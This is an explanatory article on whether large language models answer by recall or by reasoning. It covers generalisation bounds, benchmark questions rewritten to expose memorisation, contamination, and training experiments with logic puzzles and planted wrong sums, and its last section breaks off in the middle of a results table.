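# Memorisation and reasoning in large language models, and whether reasoning can carry guarantees like generalisation bounds

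## Recall, deduction and what a generalisation bound promises

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by adding the predicted token to the text and predicting again. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to assign the highest probability it can to the actual next token in web pages, textbooks, papers and computer code. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text.

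In 2022, researchers found that language models do better on simple logic and mathematics when the prompt contains worked examples or just asks them to think step by step (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Quanta Magazine, July 2026). The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are language models that write a long chain of thought without being asked. Developers usually train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. According to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these models explore, backtrack and check their work before answering, and they perform better the longer they are allowed to continue. In May 2026, a reasoning model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

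Researchers still disagree about how much large language models deduce their answers and how much they recall them from training text, partly because "memorisation" has at least three meanings.

### Three things called memorisation

The plainest kind of memorisation is word-for-word repetition. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, in which a model is given the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text. The passage counts as memorised if the model produces the other 50 exactly. Models can also reproduce much longer passages. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, its output contained 76.8% of the book in long, nearly exact runs. This is an extreme case, since most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

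A model can also learn the answer to a question without storing any passage whole. *FictionalQA* (2025) points out that models very often learn a fact from a document they cannot reproduce. A model that has learned the capital of Peru this way simply knows it, but a stored answer to a mathematics problem spoils the test, because it looks the same as a computed one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used shortened questions from MATH-500, a common set of 500 competition problems. Given the first 60% of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. Given 80%, it reached the right final answer for 63.8% of the problems.

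Those figures need some care, since models can sometimes guess the end of a question. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) measures this with problems from AIME, an American school competition. When models were shown 80% of the text, the exact-completion test flagged 8.6% of recent problems as memorised. It also flagged 6.2% of the problems from 2026, which none of the models can have seen. After correcting for such guesses, a signal remains that is specific to the Qwen2.5 models. Contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, still looks like the explanation for most of the 54.6%.

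The hardest kind to spot is a stored solution pattern, which a model applies whether or not it fits. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In the original problem, three of ten people at a round table are picked at random, and the task is to find the chance that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 runs of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can sit in any of 10 seats, with the other two on either side in either order, which makes 20 successes and an answer of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since superseded, sometimes reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12. It failed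 in half of 20 trials, and Huang and colleagues attributed 30% of those failures to this mistake.

Newer models still show this habit to some extent. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), the answers of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, depended more on how a problem looked than on what it required. But all nine ran without extended thinking, so the result doesn't establish how the same models behave when they write a long chain of thought first.

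*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) examines whether a model's recall is anchored to final answers or to the text of reasoning chains. The distinction matters for test design because changing the numbers in an old question will expose a stored answer, but a stored reasoning pattern will still work.

### Deduction, and how it mixes with recall

Multi-step deduction means reaching an answer through a series of steps, each of which follows from those before it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, trace the idea to Descartes, who saw deduction as inference that follows necessarily from things already known for certain. Their own definition of reasoning also requires that both the choice of the next step and the moment to stop depend on the results so far. The system computes a state s₁ from an input x, then s₂ from s₁, and so on, and halts at the first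 state that passes a test for being finished. A single pass through a language model has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot do this for problems of unlimited length. A chain of thought avoids this limit because the model writes down its partial results and reads them back.

Addition shows how deduction and recall fit together. A system can add two four-digit numbers by looking up the answer. There are 10,000 × 10,000 pairs, if 0000 counts as a number, so the table needs 100 million entries. Column addition, as taught in school, needs a table of only 200: for each of the 100 pairs of digits, and for an incoming carry of 0 or 1, the table gives a digit to write down and a carry to pass on. Take 2758 + 4667:

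- Units: 8 and 7 with no carry give 5, carry 1.
- Tens: 5 and 6 with a carry give 2, carry 1.
- Hundreds: 7 and 6 with a carry give 4, carry 1.
- Thousands: 2 and 4 with a carry give 7, and no columns remain.

The answer is 7425. Every line of this calculation is a lookup. The deduction is in the procedure that connects the lookups, which uses each carry to help select the next entry and stops when no columns are left. The same 200 entries are enough to add twenty-digit numbers, for which a full lookup table would need 10⁴⁰ entries.

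A system that adds in columns both recalls and reasons, so it is more useful to ask how large the recalled pieces are and whether the system puts them together correctly.

Whether a model answers a question by recall or by reasoning may also depend on how many similar questions it has seen. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics questions of some kind and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still need a real search to answer the next question, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

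### Why the difference matters when the answers are right

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues in the Quanta Magazine essay that it is more productive to ask what the models can do than to explain their successes away. This is roughly the view that if the answers are correct, it doesn't matter where they came from. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts part of this, since biologists use AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the structure of proteins, even though it works by statistical associations that nobody understands. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason", because that would let people trust a system, including in fields where nobody can easily check the result. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, says a system should be able to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not one calls that reasoning.

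A small example supports them. Chan and colleagues discuss a mechanism, found inside language models, that suppresses any name that has already been repeated and outputs the one left over. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", this rule outputs C, which is valid. Given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", it also outputs C, which does not follow. The rule would get full marks on a test made up only of arguments like the first. Chan and colleagues direct their criticism at models that have had only pre-training, which trains them only to produce plausible text. They accept correctness as a fair measure after post-training, but even then a correct answer does not show which rule produced it.

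Column addition can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose one of the 200 entries in the addition table is false, so that 7 and 6 with a carry give 3 instead of 4. If all pairs of four-digit numbers are equally likely, the faulty table still gives the right answer for about 98.6% of sums. Someone who tries 50 random sums has about an even chance of seeing no error.

Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that adequate methods for measuring reasoning in general do not yet exist. For decades, however, statisticians have known exactly how many tests are enough to answer a narrower question.

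### The simplest generalisation bound

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits, with stated confidence, the error of a learned rule on new cases. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) leads up to the simplest such bound with a rule that only memorises. The rule stores the label of every example it has met and answers 0 to everything else. It makes no mistakes on the stored examples but is wrong on half of new cases, because half of them have the label 1. A perfect fit to the training examples therefore doesn't ensure low error on new cases, and a guarantee also requires some limit on the rules the learner may choose from.

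Suppose that a random source produces questions, each with one correct answer. The error of a rule is the probability that it gets the next question from this source wrong. Before seeing any data, the learner settles on a finite set H of candidate rules, the hypothesis class, and |H| is the number of rules in it. The learner then receives m examples, which come independently from the same source, and picks a rule from H that gets all of them right. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule has an error of at most ε, provided that

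m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof takes three steps.

1. Consider one bad rule, with an error above ε. It gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. Since the examples are independent, it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad rules. The chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
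3. Require this to be no more than δ, take logarithms, and the inequality follows.

A rule that passes is "probably approximately correct", the phrase behind the abbreviation PAC: δ accounts for the "probably" and ε for the "approximately".

Now put in numbers. Let H hold 2^1000 rules, as many as 1,000 bits can distinguish, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then ln|H| is 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and their sum divided by 0.05 is about 14,000 examples. Almost all of that pays for the size of the class. Each further bit costs another 14 examples, whereas going from 99% to 99.99% confidence costs only 92 in total. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, accordingly reads ln|H| as a description cost, the price of singling out one rule from the class. (For infinite classes, learning theory replaces it with other measures, such as the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that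 a class can label in every possible way.)

The formula also gives very different sample sizes for the two ways of adding. Each entry in a column table has 20 possible contents, ten digits times two carries, so there are 20^200 such tables. With the same ε and δ, about 12,000 random sums are enough. Full lookup tables would need about 20 billion, roughly 200 times as many sums as exist. The column procedure needs fewer examples because a learner restricted to it has far fewer ways to fit them by luck.

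The bound requires far fewer examples if the rule is fixed before anyone sees the data. For one finished system tested on questions drawn afterwards, |H| = 1 and ln|H| = 0, so with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the requirement is ln(20)/0.01, or 300 tests. If the system answers all 300 correctly, its error is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a system that errs 1% of the time would pass them all with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The calculation doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so it holds for a language model of any size. Drug regulators rely on the same calculation. If none of n patients suffers a given side effect, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3/n, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this does not show the drug to be free of the effect.

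If someone runs 100 systems and reports one that passed, they have chosen it after seeing the data, so |H| is 100 and the number of tests needed rises to about 760. The bound also assumes a perfect score. If the chosen rule makes some mistakes, the general version of the theorem that Zhao proves has 2ε² in the denominator instead of ε, and the 14,000 examples become about 140,000.

The easiest condition to break is that the examples are drawn independently from one source. Three hundred tests made by writing ten near-identical versions of 30 problems may be worth little more than 30 tests, and passing 30 tests without error only limits the error rate to about 10%. If the test questions were in the model's training data, a perfect score supports conclusions only about questions from that data, not about new ones.

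### What a counterpart for reasoning would have to supply

Even when every condition is met, the bound applies only to the source that supplied the examples. Zhao notes that classical bounds leave out changes of distribution and transfer to new tasks, among other things. The faulty column table, for example, gets 1.4% of random four-digit sums wrong, but nearly 40% of hundred-digit sums, because longer sums give the false entry many more chances to come up.

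The bound also doesn't cover any single answer, because ε is an average. The faulty table gets 2758 + 4667 wrong every time, and the 98.6% of sums it gets right don't help a user who needs that one. The remedy is to check each answer separately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, in which a fixed verifier questions the model about every answer. The verifier must reject false answers from any system, and only the model's success rate in convincing it is averaged over a source of questions.

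The bound does not account for intermediate steps, so an answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out counts the same as one reached by a sound derivation. For this reason, Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to grade the written steps on whether each is valid and whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

A full counterpart for reasoning would therefore guarantee roughly that, after m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system produces a chain of valid steps from premises to conclusion on all but a fraction ε of the problems from a stated source. That source may include problems that are longer than the training examples or combine familiar steps in new ways. To prove such a guarantee, researchers would have to define a valid step, find a quantity to replace ln|H|, and work out how ε grows with the number of steps. Guaranteeing one particular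 answer also requires checking that answer.

For column addition, such a guarantee is easy to get. Suppose the learner already knows the procedure and sees random four-digit sums with every column worked correctly. About 650 of these sums are enough to include all 200 table entries with 99% probability. A learner that copies the entries then has an error-free table. Each column comes out right if the carry into it was right, so every sum is correct at any length. A guarantee is harder to get for a language model because it isn't given the procedure or a complete list of steps and has to learn both from text.

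## Benchmark questions rewritten so that a remembered answer fails

Because a stored answer looks the same as a computed one, researchers edit test questions until recall and deduction predict different answers.

In one problem from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Two systems could give this answer without working it out, one by having stored the number 624 and the other by having stored the pattern of multiplying all the numbers in the text and then by 52 weeks.

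| Version of the question | Correct answer | Stored answer | Stored pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 624 | 624 | 624 |
| Twice a week, Maria writes three pages to each of two cousins | 624 | 624 | 624 |
| James writes five pages to each of three friends, twice a week | 1,560 | 624 | 1,560 |
| Twice a week, James writes one three-page letter and photocopies it, so that two friends get it | 312 | 624 | 624 |

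Replacing James with Maria keeps the meaning of the question, so a system that recognises the problem can still use its stored answer. Only a system whose memory depends on the exact words will fail. New numbers change the meaning, so the stored answer no longer works, but a stored pattern for solving the problem still does. To test for reliance on a stored pattern, an edit has to change how the quantities relate to each other, as the photocopies do.

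Wrong answers also help distinguish recall from ordinary mistakes. A system that answers 624 to the five-page version has almost certainly remembered that answer, whereas one that answers 1,506 has probably made a slip.

### Arithmetic in base 9 and other changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created "counterfactual" versions of 11 tasks, such as addition, programming and chess, in which one of the usual assumptions is false. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all long since superseded.

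Their simplest example is two-digit addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. Take 27 + 62. In base 10 the answer is 89. In base 9, 7 and 2 make nine, so the units column gives 0, carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carry make nine again, which gives another 0, carry 1, and the answer is 100. The procedure is ordinary column addition with a different table of digit sums. A system that has only stored the results of base-10 sums will answer 89. (The sum has to involve a carry, since 12 + 34 is 46 in both bases.)

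When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether it had misunderstood what base 9 is, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number after a given one, which tests whether it carries at the right point. It got 90% of those right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the gap.

Other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting what a program does fell from 73.5% in ordinary Python to 24.8% in an invented version that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether a chess opening is legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped places, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises were rewritten to contradict common sense.

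GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which looks like an effect of memory. But 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%, and a single example raised its base-8 score from 60.2% to 97.3%. Since one example can't supply the answers to hundreds of other sums, GPT-4 could evidently carry out the procedure in base 8 but often failed to do so without a demonstration. Wu and colleagues reject a strict choice between reasoning and reciting, and note that models that did well on the usual version of a task mostly did well on the altered one too.

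### New questions and new numbers

A simpler approach is to write new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. They kept the resulting set, GSM1k, private. A model can't solve these problems by recalling stored answers, though a stored solution pattern may still help.

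The comparison only works if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, and Zhang and colleagues checked this. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Another 19 people tried to pick the new problem out of groups of four old problems and one new one, and were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.

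The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test questions tended to have larger drops (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), which suggests some of those questions were in their training data.

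But even the contaminated models solved many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% and still got more than half of GSM1k right. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept test questions out of just that model's training data. They think it more likely that Mistral Large had also seen the questions but had learned to solve such problems anyway. If so, evidence that a model has seen a test doesn't show that its score depended on having seen it.

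In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) automated the rewriting of questions. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 50 versions of the same 100-question test, which they ran on 25 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

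The size of the effect varied a lot between models. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. The variation in scores between the 50 versions is weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest. If a model had a 79% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3, so random slips are enough to explain their variation. 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the average variant, but this is also hard to interpret because all of them took the same 100 questions. If the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, most models would do better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues did try to prevent this by choosing new numbers from similar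 ranges.

Their last experiment, which added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't change the answer, had a much larger effect. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across the whole test, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 77.4%, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and the small Phi-3-mini scored 18%. Most of the models tried did no better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause.

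Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. GPT-4o's results with new numbers don't support this. The kiwi problems do support it, because subtracting an irrelevant number looks just like applying a stored pattern where it doesn't fit, but there is also another explanation, discussed below.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

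In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the correct option in each multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, depending on the model, with much smaller drops for models trained for reasoning. Several models did worse than guessing, which means they were drawn to wrong options. The 16 models, listed in the preprint *None of the Others* (2025), range from Llama-2-7B to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, so none dates from 2026.

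Sánchez Salido and colleagues also compared MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, with a private set. Before the edit, models did slightly better on the private questions, which would be unexpected if they succeeded mainly because they had seen the public ones. After the edit, scores fell more on the public questions than on the private ones, which suggests some contamination. Professional translation between English and Spanish made almost no difference, so what the models had learned was not tied to the exact words.

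It is less clear that this test measures deduction. Sánchez Salido and colleagues say that a model must rule out every other option before it can choose the new one. But a model asked for the capital of Peru can remember Lima, fail to find it among the options and pick "None of the other answers", which takes one recalled fact and one comparison. A model that fails such a question has probably matched it to the most plausible option instead of settling on an answer first. That is a weakness, but a different one from being unable to carry out several steps.

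Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, tested GPT-4o, LLaMA3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3 on questions about characters in stories. Accuracy fell by up to 45.2% when they restricted the models' use of word-for-word memory. When they only prompted the models to recall selectively, performance stayed at a similar level. They consider some recall legitimate, since a reader of a story is supposed to use background knowledge.

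Another way to prevent recall is to generate each question during the test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates 44 kinds of problem, from sorting to Sudoku, each with more than 10¹⁵ possible instances, so a model is very unlikely to have seen any particular one. Of the 101 models tested, even strong ones struggled with the hardest group of problems, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2%. GPT-5's overall accuracy dropped by 16.8% when it could not use tools such as running code. However, these problems are also hard, and larger puzzles are harder still, so low scores rule out neither reasoning nor recall.

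Language models used to often get trick questions wrong when the questions resembled familiar puzzles. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions, Claude Fable scored 81.9%, against 83.7% for people. The difference means little because the human figure comes from only nine participants. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model.

In November 2026, Google researchers published the most recent test of this kind, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The five best of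 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%.

Even without memorisation, a system that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time, which explains part of that fall. The choice of questions also lowered the scores, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The exam is good evidence that the best models are still unreliable on easy tasks, but it is weak evidence about recall, and Kelly and colleagues don't present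 it as a test of that.

### Contamination and the random-reward results

Developers can look for contamination directly, because they have the training data. They commonly remove any document that shares too many word sequences with a test, as Zhang and colleagues describe. This can miss a paraphrase or a translation. Outsiders usually can't see the data and have to infer contamination from indirect signs in the model's behaviour. They can check whether the model completes test questions from their opening words, whether it assigns unusually high probability to them, whether it does better on the original wording than on a variant, or whether its scores fall on questions published after its training.

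In 2025, undetected contamination probably misled researchers studying reinforcement learning. In the usual method, a model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Some researchers replaced the check with random rewards, which were unrelated to whether the answers were right, and the model's reasoning still seemed to improve. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

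The gains were largely limited to Qwen. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same training. Even for Qwen, most of the improvement vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* used the completion test described earlier to find a likely reason. The same Qwen model could complete the text of more than half of the MATH-500 questions, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. The researchers then built RandomCalculation, which generates new arithmetic problems of any length that no model could have seen. On those problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If this explanation is right, random rewards had mostly made it easier for Qwen to produce solutions it already remembered.

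One competing explanation involves clipping, a standard limit on how far a single training step can change a model. Clipping can favour outputs that were already likely, and Qwen often reasoned in the style of computer code, which suits mathematics problems. Other researchers, however, calculated that clipping has too small an effect to matter, and they found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes the role of contamination, at least for its own training problems, because none of its datasets appear among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. That list may be incomplete, and the absence of those datasets doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on the test questions.

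*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that random rewards can bring out any useful behaviour the starting model can already produce. The researchers trained OLMo-2 models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. If this account is right, the behaviour brought out could be remembered solutions in one model and a real but unused skill in another. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, but the competing studies agree that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model. A gain on MATH-500 alone is therefore not good evidence that a training method improves reasoning.

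### Other causes of a drop, and what a stable score can hide

Edited questions often differ from the originals in other ways that matter, such as difficulty, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself show that a model was recalling answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 may be harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, and that base 9 may be harder because the sums are longer on average. They also doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately made some questions harder. One asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, which comes to $31. In the hardest version, the rate falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount applies to bills above $10, so the answer is $18. On problems with two added clauses of this sort, the instruction-trained version of Gemma2-9B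 fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, but any system that makes occasional mistakes will do worse when there are more chances to make them. The score of o1-preview didn't fall (92.7% before, 94% after).

In the kiwi problems, by contrast, the calculation is no harder, but a distracting clause says that five of the kiwis are small. Facts in a school exercise are usually there for a reason, so a reader may reasonably wonder whether to leave the small ones out. Subtracting them misjudges what the question means, which is a mistake in reading as much as in reasoning. It still counts as a failure, particularly if the model never considers the other interpretation, but it is a different failure from repeating an old answer.

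An unfamiliar format can also lower a score. For example, "None of the other answers" may rarely be the correct option in the exams in models' training data. Marking errors can lower scores too. The program that marked GSM1k took the last number in each response as the answer, so it could mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues had people extract the badly formatted answers for some of the models and found no major change in the results.

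People do worse on altered questions too. Most adults would be slow and error-prone at adding in base 9, but that wouldn't show that they can't add. Wu and colleagues reply that people could get the answers with enough time. This is plausible, but the fair comparison is then with a model that also has time to work, which is a good reason not to apply the 2023 base-9 figures to current reasoning models. Mirzadeh and colleagues wouldn't expect a schoolchild who understands the mathematics to vary so much when only the names change, but they didn't measure this. GSM1k provides much stronger evidence on this point because people attempted both the original and new questions and did no worse on the new ones.

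People also remember puzzles, so a human baseline can be contaminated in much the same way as a model's score. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave online participants some well-known puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, along with some newly written ones. To account for this contamination, it asked participants which puzzles they had seen before and counted the tempting answers separately for seen and unseen puzzles.

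It is no safer to infer reasoning from a score that holds up. GPT-4o keeps its score when all the numbers in the 100 questions change, so it has not merely stored their answers, but it may have stored a solution pattern for each question. Fresh problems don't settle this either, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. Their BeyondBench guards against memory of exact instances, and they count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning. That is fair for a strategy that always works, such as column addition, but less fair for "multiply all the numbers, then multiply by 52", which happens to work for most questions about James and his letters.

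Using a remembered pattern and reasoning give different answers only on questions that look alike but need different solutions, such as the photocopied letters or the round-table problem that Huang and colleagues altered. Even there, a wrong answer shows only that the model used the pattern that time, and it may still be capable of something else. GPT-4, for example, got most base-9 sums wrong, then got most of them right after a few examples. Researchers can better tell when a model relies on memory if they control exactly what it has seen, as they can when they train a model themselves on small logic puzzles such as those about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie.

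## Models that memorise and compute at the same time

Researchers who train a model themselves can compare its answers to the training problems with its answers to altered versions of those problems and to new ones. If they have access to the network's internals, they can also examine what it computes before it answers.

### Logic puzzles learned by heart

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver works out which is which from one statement by each. In one puzzle, Oliver says "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", and Jacob says "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight". Jacob is claiming that they are either both knights or both knaves.

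- If Jacob is a knight, the claim is true, so Oliver is also a knight.
- If Jacob is a knave, the claim is false, so Oliver is of the other kind, which again makes Oliver a knight.
- Oliver is a knight either way, so Oliver's own statement is true and Jacob is a knave.

If one word changes, so that Oliver says "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight", he is still a knight by the same argument, but Jacob is now a knight too. A system that has stored the old answer gets this version wrong.

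Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates such puzzles, solves them and alters them. They used it to train two small models, Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on puzzles with two to eight inhabitants, usually 1,000 puzzles of a single size. Some training runs included worked steps, and others gave only the puzzle and its answer. To measure memorisation, they counted the correct answers that did not survive a small change to the puzzle:

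memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is (90 − 40)/100 = 0.5. A model that solves nothing scores 0, so a low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high.

Ordinary mistakes also raise the score, but only by a limited amount. If a model solves any puzzle, original or altered, with probability p and makes its mistakes at random, it will solve the original and fail the altered version in a fraction p(1 − p) of cases, which is never more than 0.25. On eight-person training puzzles, Xie and colleagues found scores of about 0.5. Random mistakes can't explain that unless the altered puzzles were harder, and the program that altered them was designed to keep the difficulty about the same.

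Changing the logic of a puzzle lowered accuracy more than changing the names or reordering the statements, so what the models had stored was not tied to the exact wording. One wording change was an exception: when the puzzle defined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, the models got almost everything wrong. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. If so, this failure has more to do with that general association than with memory of particular puzzles.

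The same training also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Models trained on one size of puzzle mostly improved on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Guessing would solve one in 256. There are about 10²⁴ puzzles of this size, so the training set contained only a tiny fraction of them.

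Memorisation and skill grew together partly because of how the memorisation score is defined. It equals the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after the change. As Llama3-8B trained, that share fell, but accuracy rose faster, so the score increased. In a hypothetical example, a model at first solves 40 of 100 puzzles and fails 32 of those 40 when they are altered. Later it solves 95 and fails 52 of those when they are altered. The score rises from 0.32 to 0.52, while the number of puzzles the model solves in both versions rises from 8 to 43.

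Xie and colleagues say they don't know how the skill develops when a model sees only answers. They looked for traces of it in Llama3-8B's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. They gave the model puzzles followed by a true or false conclusion, such as "Jacob is a knave", and fitted a linear classifier that used the activations to tell true conclusions from false ones. The classifier did this almost perfectly in the middle layers, and it needed later layers for puzzles with more people. Its accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they scored it on the same 400 statements they had fitted it to, and a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can fit 400 points however they are labelled. The same procedure worked much less well on the model before its puzzle training, which is more informative.

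Xie and colleagues also found that Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong, which is hard to interpret. They suggest that it learned from the parts of the answers that were still right. But they switched the identities of a random number of people in each answer, from one to all, so on average three of the five identities in a five-person answer were false. GPT-4o-mini improved when up to half of the training answers to five-person puzzles were wrong, but not when all of them were.

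Xie and colleagues also raise the possibility that their models learned shortcuts that work for only some puzzles. An accuracy of 52% is consistent with this. The models had certainly memorised, and they had certainly learned something that applied to new puzzles, but the experiment doesn't show that they learned the full procedure.

### Planted wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) planted wrong answers in the training data to make memorised answers easy to tell from computed ones. They trained a small network from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a false sum. For example, the training data gave 7143 for 3012 + 2473 instead of 5485. Every digit of a false sum differed from the corresponding digit of the true sum, so the network could produce the false sum only by memorising it.

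By the end of training, the network gave nearly all the planted answers and also got nearly all new sums right. It had learned to add first. About 4,000 steps into training, it was giving the correct answers to almost all the planted sums, although it had never seen those answers. Only after step 5,000 did it begin to replace them with the false ones. (Networks don't always learn in this order. In other experiments, they have memorised their training examples long before they could handle new ones.)

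Du and colleagues then tested whether the trained network produced a planted answer by skipping the addition and recalling the stored number directly, or by doing the addition and then overriding the result. They applied the network's final output step to the activations from each layer, as if that layer were the last. They looked only at the first digit of the answer, because it largely decides the rest. When they supplied the true first digit for a sum with a planted answer, the network completed the true answer almost perfectly.

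| First digit read from the network, on planted sums | True sum | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer | about 50% | about 10% |
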